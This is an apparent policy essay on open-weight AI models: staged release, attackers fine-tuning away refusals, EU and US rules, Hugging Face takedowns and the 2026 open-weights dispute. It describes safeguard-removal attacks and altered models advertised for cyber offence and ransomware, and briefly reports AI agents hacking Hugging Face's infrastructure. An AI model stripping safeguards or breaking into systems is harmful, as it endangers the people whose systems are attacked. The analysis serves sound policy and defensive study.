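In this invented example, a company trains a reasoning model that is good at finding software flaws. As released, the model would refuse 97% of malicious cyber requests and build a working exploit in 10% of test tasks. If the company looked only at these results, it might choose the green zone.

The company then fine-tunes the model maliciously, as an attacker would. The altered model refuses almost no requests and succeeds on 25% of the exploit tasks, compared with 12% for the best open-weight model already available, altered in the same way. The green zone requires that altered versions also pose acceptable risk, so the company chooses yellow. It hosts the model with filters, gives security teams early access, and lets two outside laboratories test the weights under contract.

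The next table shows how new evidence might change the decision.

| New evidence | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Further training raises the refusal rate from 97% to 99.5% | Stay yellow | An attacker can still remove the refusals |
| The company detects no serious misuse in two weeks of hosting | Stay yellow | Attackers may be waiting for the weights |
| The altered model's exploits work only on software that nearly everyone has already updated | Move towards green | It lacks an ability that attackers need |
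| Security teams find and fix most of the flaws that the model can exploit | Move towards green | Society has become more resilient |
| Another developer releases a model that scores 24% after the same alteration | Perhaps move towards green | The marginal risk is smaller, but the absolute risk is unchanged |
| With better tools, the altered model breaks into well-defended networks without help in six of ten trials | Move to red | It crosses the company's red line for cyberattacks |

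The last decision assumes that the company set its red line at unaided attacks on defended networks. If the company had instead required success in most real attacks, the same result might leave the model in yellow. The two moves towards green also depend on judgement. One reviewer might accept fixes for 80% of the flaws while another wants 99%, and the framework gives no way to choose between them.

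The refusal rate is often the easiest of these results to improve and the one that affects the release decision least. A developer short of time would learn more by having outsiders try to break the model's safeguards with access to the weights.

### What staging can reveal

Casper and colleagues see staged release as a way to watch for unexpected uses and revise the safeguards or the release plan while that is still possible. Thousands of users will try things that a test team didn't think of. They may find a jailbreak, which the developer can train the model to resist before publishing the weights. They may also connect the model to tools that make it more capable than it was in the tests.

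Releasing a model first as a hosted service provides little evidence about tampering, because users can't change the weights. To get that evidence, the developer has to give the weights to outside testers or run the tests itself. Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access before release. Such access carries a risk, because a leaked copy would be as hard to recall as a published one.

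Hosted use is also a weak guide to how often people will misuse the weights. If a developer monitors 100,000 users and detects no serious misuse, the true rate could still be about 3 in 100,000, since there would be a 5% chance of seeing no cases at that rate. A million later users would then include about 30 serious misusers. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the developer would notice every case and that later users resemble the early ones. Someone planning a crime has little reason to use a monitored service when the developer has announced that the weights will be out in two weeks.

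Staging can therefore give defenders a head start and developers better information, but both benefits come before the weights are released. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable cyber models, and they can keep that rule for as long as they host the models. Z.AI could apply a similar rule for only two weeks. Axios reports that Z.AI acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. The model's Hugging Face page has since shown about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

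Tse and colleagues say a developer might move a model to the red zone after publishing it. They say the response then has to come from the wider ecosystem. In practice, that means relying on the websites that distribute copies of the model and the companies that host them.

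## Laws, hosting platforms and the dispute over restricting open weights

Websites and hosting companies mostly decide for themselves what to do about altered models, because the new AI laws place most duties on developers. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act that a developer who uploads a model to an online repository is responsible for it, even though another company runs the repository.

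### What the EU AI Act requires of open-weight developers

The AI Act covers any "general-purpose" model that a company offers in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* usually counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, about what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters. K2-Think and almost every other reasoning model would qualify. Publishing weights for download counts as offering the model, even if the download is free.

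The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the main provision, requires developers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

Open-weight developers can skip the first two duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. They don't have to publish the training data. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that the other two still apply because open weights don't necessarily reveal much about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

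| Duty | Exempt open-weight model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of training data | Yes | Yes |
| Risk evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | Yes |

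Some well-known open-weight models may not qualify for the exemption, because the Commission requires a "truly free and open-source license" without monetisation. Z.AI's security-review condition for GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's limits on commercial use of its biggest Qwen 3.8-Max model would probably disqualify those models. Z.AI may have taken on extra paperwork by adding its condition, unless GLM-5.3 counts as a systemic risk and couldn't have been exempt anyway.

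A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that line. A common estimate of training computation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Alibaba has said that it trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens. For K2-Think's 32-billion-parameter base model, that gives about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, roughly a third of the threshold.

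A developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't belong among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence and meet all the duties while the Commission decides. It can't cite the model's safeguards as grounds for escaping the classification. That rule makes sense for open-weight models, because other people can remove their safeguards.

The comparison with the most advanced models is less suited to open-weight models. The Commission expects the bar to rise as capabilities improve, so a developer whose model trails the best closed models by several months can argue that it should leave the category. But a model doesn't become less useful to an attacker when a closed model overtakes it.

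Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These last two duties are less useful once a model is published openly, because anyone can download the weights and the developer won't hear about most incidents involving downloaded copies. Developers can carry out the evaluation before release, but the FAQ doesn't specify whether the tests must cover copies with their safeguards removed.

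### Who answers for a modified model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a new model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission suggests checking whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Removing safeguards takes far less than a third of the computation used to train the original model. O'Brien and colleagues trained the *Deep Ignorance* models on 550 billion tokens, and their longest attack used 305 million, so it took about 0.06% of the original computation. It would have to be about 600 times as long to reach a third.

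Teams that do much more work can also stay below the threshold. K2-Think's developers would have had to train Alibaba's model on about 6 trillion more tokens to reach it, and they almost certainly used far fewer. K2-Think has a new name and its own safety profile, but its developers probably took on no new duties under this test. K2 Think V2 is different because the university trained the base model itself.

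The Commission has some room to go further. The one-third compute test is only indicative, and removing the refusals from a very capable model could significantly change its systemic risk with hardly any computation. However, the FAQ treats that test as decisive. The rules also apply only to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", which may exclude a hobbyist who uploads an altered copy for free. A company that sells access to an altered model would be easier to bring under the rules. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could interpret the Act differently.

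Anyone who modifies a model beyond the threshold usually has to document only the changes and the new training data. If it is a model with systemic risk, they take on all of the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

### Fines, recalls and copies already downloaded

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Qwen2.5, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

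Article 93 of the EU AI Act also allows the European Commission to ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An open-weight developer could comply with a recall only by deleting the files from its own Hugging Face page, which would not remove copies that others had already downloaded. A recall would therefore achieve most in the first hours after release, when the Commission is least likely to have finished an evaluation.

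The rules are also harder to enforce against developers outside the EU. A foreign developer of a systemic-risk model must appoint a representative in the EU whom the Commission can contact, but an exempt developer doesn't have to. A developer can also exclude the EU in its licence. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes responsible for the model. Companies that build on a model can report suspected breaches through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

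### State laws and interest in Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, covers open-weight developers because it defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to modify and copy. The law applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Their developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

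A model of K2-Think's size would need about 520 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold, almost 30 times as many as Alibaba used. The law therefore covers only the largest training runs, although a small model can gain much of its ability by training on a larger model's outputs.

In May 2026, NPR reported on a demonstration in Congress, not a bill. House members watched researchers demonstrate altered models in late April, according to WXXI News. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said afterwards that it was frightening how readily available some of the software was on "kind of the black market", though people can download altered models openly from Hugging Face.

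### What Hugging Face prohibits and what it removed

Hugging Face can take down an altered model without waiting for a regulator. Its content policy, dated 10 April 2025, bans content designed to damage or break into systems and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. Before uploading a model, users must also take steps to minimise the risk that someone could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas's index describes this as a rule for Australian users, but the sentence it quotes is not limited to them. Hugging Face can also suspend accounts and moderate other material as machine learning develops.

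None of these clauses bans a model simply because it doesn't refuse requests. The rule on pro-terror material comes closest, since someone who removes a model's refusals and adds no other protection has arguably not minimised the risk. The ban on malicious code is harder to apply, because many unaltered models sometimes write such code too.

On 11 November 2026, Transformer reported on how Hugging Face had applied its policy. According to 何's summary of the report, the company had removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 in early October whose maker advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Other altered models from the same maker were still online, including a version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another uploader's version of GLM-5.3 was also still online, and that uploader claimed to have tested it successfully at producing ransomware.

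If that claim is true, the model seems to break the ban on malicious code as clearly as the one Hugging Face removed. The company may be acting mainly on how people describe their models, or only on the models it happens to notice. The source doesn't explain what prompted the removal. If Hugging Face acts on descriptions, an uploader can delete a few words and keep sharing the same weights.

Hugging Face relies partly on its users to find problems. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that anyone can report a model's page, which opens a public discussion. User reporting is a slow way to police tens of thousands of altered models, many of them repackaged copies of one another. Stricter removals would push some models to other sites. The developer of one popular tool for removing safeguards told NPR that he is working to keep the tool available if platforms start taking altered models down.

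Experts disagree about how strict Hugging Face should be. Alan Woodward thinks the company should discuss its hosting policy because these models carry obvious risks, but he accepts that they help professionals investigate security flaws. The AI researcher Andrew Arditi wants a compromise that lets people customise models without removing nearly all their safeguards.

### The July letter against restrictions

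In July 2026, soon after Kimi K3 came out, news outlets claimed that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with a joint letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 25 signatories at first according to Lichtenberg (2026), 77 a few days later according to PPC Land, and 235 by 2 August according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

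The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now runs much of the internet. They say that open weights let companies and universities build on advanced models without training their own, increase competition, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They ask the government to provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers, fund shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

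They also concede that nobody can control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. Their strongest argument is that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability to find and fix weaknesses. They add that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

The letter cites no studies or incidents. The best evidence for its argument about defence comes from Hugging Face, one of the signatories. The company turned to GLM-5.2 when closed models refused to help investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure* reports that the company ran the model on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 of the attacker's recorded actions in hours instead of days, without sending stolen passwords to an outside company.

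A closed model with an exception for verified investigators could have solved the refusal problem, but using it would still have meant sending the records off-site.

The comparison with open-source software is weaker, because people at risk from a flaw in ordinary software can install a fix, but they can't fix an attacker's copy of a model. The signatories want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms", but these would come too late for weights that are already public.

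### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that refused to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on the Anthropic website on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government could build more powerful AI than the United States has, and he thinks it doesn't matter whether that AI is open. His second worry is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open weights may increase that risk, but he argues that stopping American businesses from using them wouldn't reduce it, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

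He proposes tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale copying of closed models through their outputs, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He accepts that the tests would have to be global and would need China's cooperation.

Amodei's strongest argument is that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Giving everyone access would then help attackers more than defenders. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines, as evidence that defence is slow. He has less evidence that a model could make the attack quick, and he presents this as a concern that tests should resolve.

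The signatories and Amodei agree on more than the public argument suggested. Both oppose a ban and want targeted rules on the copying of closed models. They differ mainly on what should happen before anyone knows how dangerous a model is. The signatories want to allow release until there is evidence of harm, while Amodei wants the model tested first.

Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails testing. The developer of a closed model could improve its filters and test it again. For an open-weight model, a realistic test would include copies with the safeguards removed, so the developer might be able to pass only by making the model less capable. Mandatory testing could therefore amount to a ban on open weights above some level of capability. That may be the right policy for biological weapons, but the signatories have reason to see mandatory testing as a restriction.

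#### Who would profit

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports accusations that Anthropic wanted to protect its closed models from competition. Amodei points out that he opposes a ban, which would have given them that protection. Still, his first two measures would slow Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic, and large companies could afford mandatory tests more easily than small ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

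The signatories have interests too. The State of AI notes that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models, and that Microsoft hosts both open and closed models. Google and OpenAI earn their money mainly from closed models, which makes their support a little more persuasive, but both also publish open-weight ones. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against malicious users, also signed. According to 何, its chief executive, George Kurtz, was warning by November that open-weight models had no guardrails and would attract such users.

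The disagreement about testing continued in August. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, whom The State of AI calls the administration's AI czar, opposed a regulatory agency, calling it "a DMV for AI". He argued that models would have to queue for approval and that China would not adopt the same rules. In July, he had reportedly been among the officials worried about Chinese open-weight models. An American testing requirement could apply to Chinese models offered in the United States, but it would not stop Moonshot AI from publishing weights in China.

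### Public benchmarks, removal tests and duties for hosts

Also in July 2026, the director of Tech Against Terrorism proposed three measures more specific than anything in the letter or the reply: public safety benchmarks, tests of whether a model's safeguards can be removed, and duties for companies that host models.

He wants the benchmarks to treat terrorism as a separate category and to measure a model's willingness to help separately from the usefulness of its answers. In his organisation's pilot, the share of requests that models complied with rose from 17% to 42% when the testers changed only the stated reason, from an openly harmful purpose to research. A benchmark with one version of each request would miss this difference. If every request were published, developers could train their models to refuse those exact words, so the testers would have to keep some private.

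The EU could require such a benchmark for models with systemic risk, because their developers already have to run standardised evaluations. The United States has less power to do so. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, agencies must set up a voluntary review before release and a classified way of measuring cyber capabilities, so developers can decline the review, and the public won't see the classified results. Once the weights are out, anyone can run a benchmark without permission, so a government needs to compel developers only if it wants the results before release.

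The second measure would have developers try to remove their own model's safeguards before release and publish the results. Tech Against Terrorism's director knew of no major open-weight release with a published test of this kind, but OpenAI had published one for gpt-oss 11 months earlier. Allowing release only if the safeguards survived would block almost every open-weight model, since TamperBench's attacks defeated all 21 models tested. The director suggests a controlled release, or none, when the safeguards are removable and the model is also highly capable, so in practice the decision would depend almost entirely on capability.

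Removal tests are the easiest of the three measures to check, because outsiders with the weights can repeat the developer's test and expose a false result, though only after the release. The Commission could demand the tests from developers of systemic-risk models as part of their adversarial testing. It could reach a Chinese laboratory through the laboratory's EU representative, but it would have little leverage over one that earns nothing in Europe.

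The third measure would require websites that distribute models, and companies that run them for customers, to check who is using altered copies at scale. A government could enforce this against any host on its territory, because a host has an address, a bank account and paying customers. The measure would also affect the models that matter most, since few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves. The American start-up that sells access to a less restricted version of GLM-5.3 would be an obvious candidate for enforcement, but legislators would first have to pass a law that covers it.

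Such a duty would have to distinguish between kinds of host. A company that serves a model under its own name knows which weights it is running, but one that only rents out processors may have to inspect its customers' files to find out. Some customers would move to a host in a more permissive country, and the duty wouldn't cover small altered models on people's laptops.
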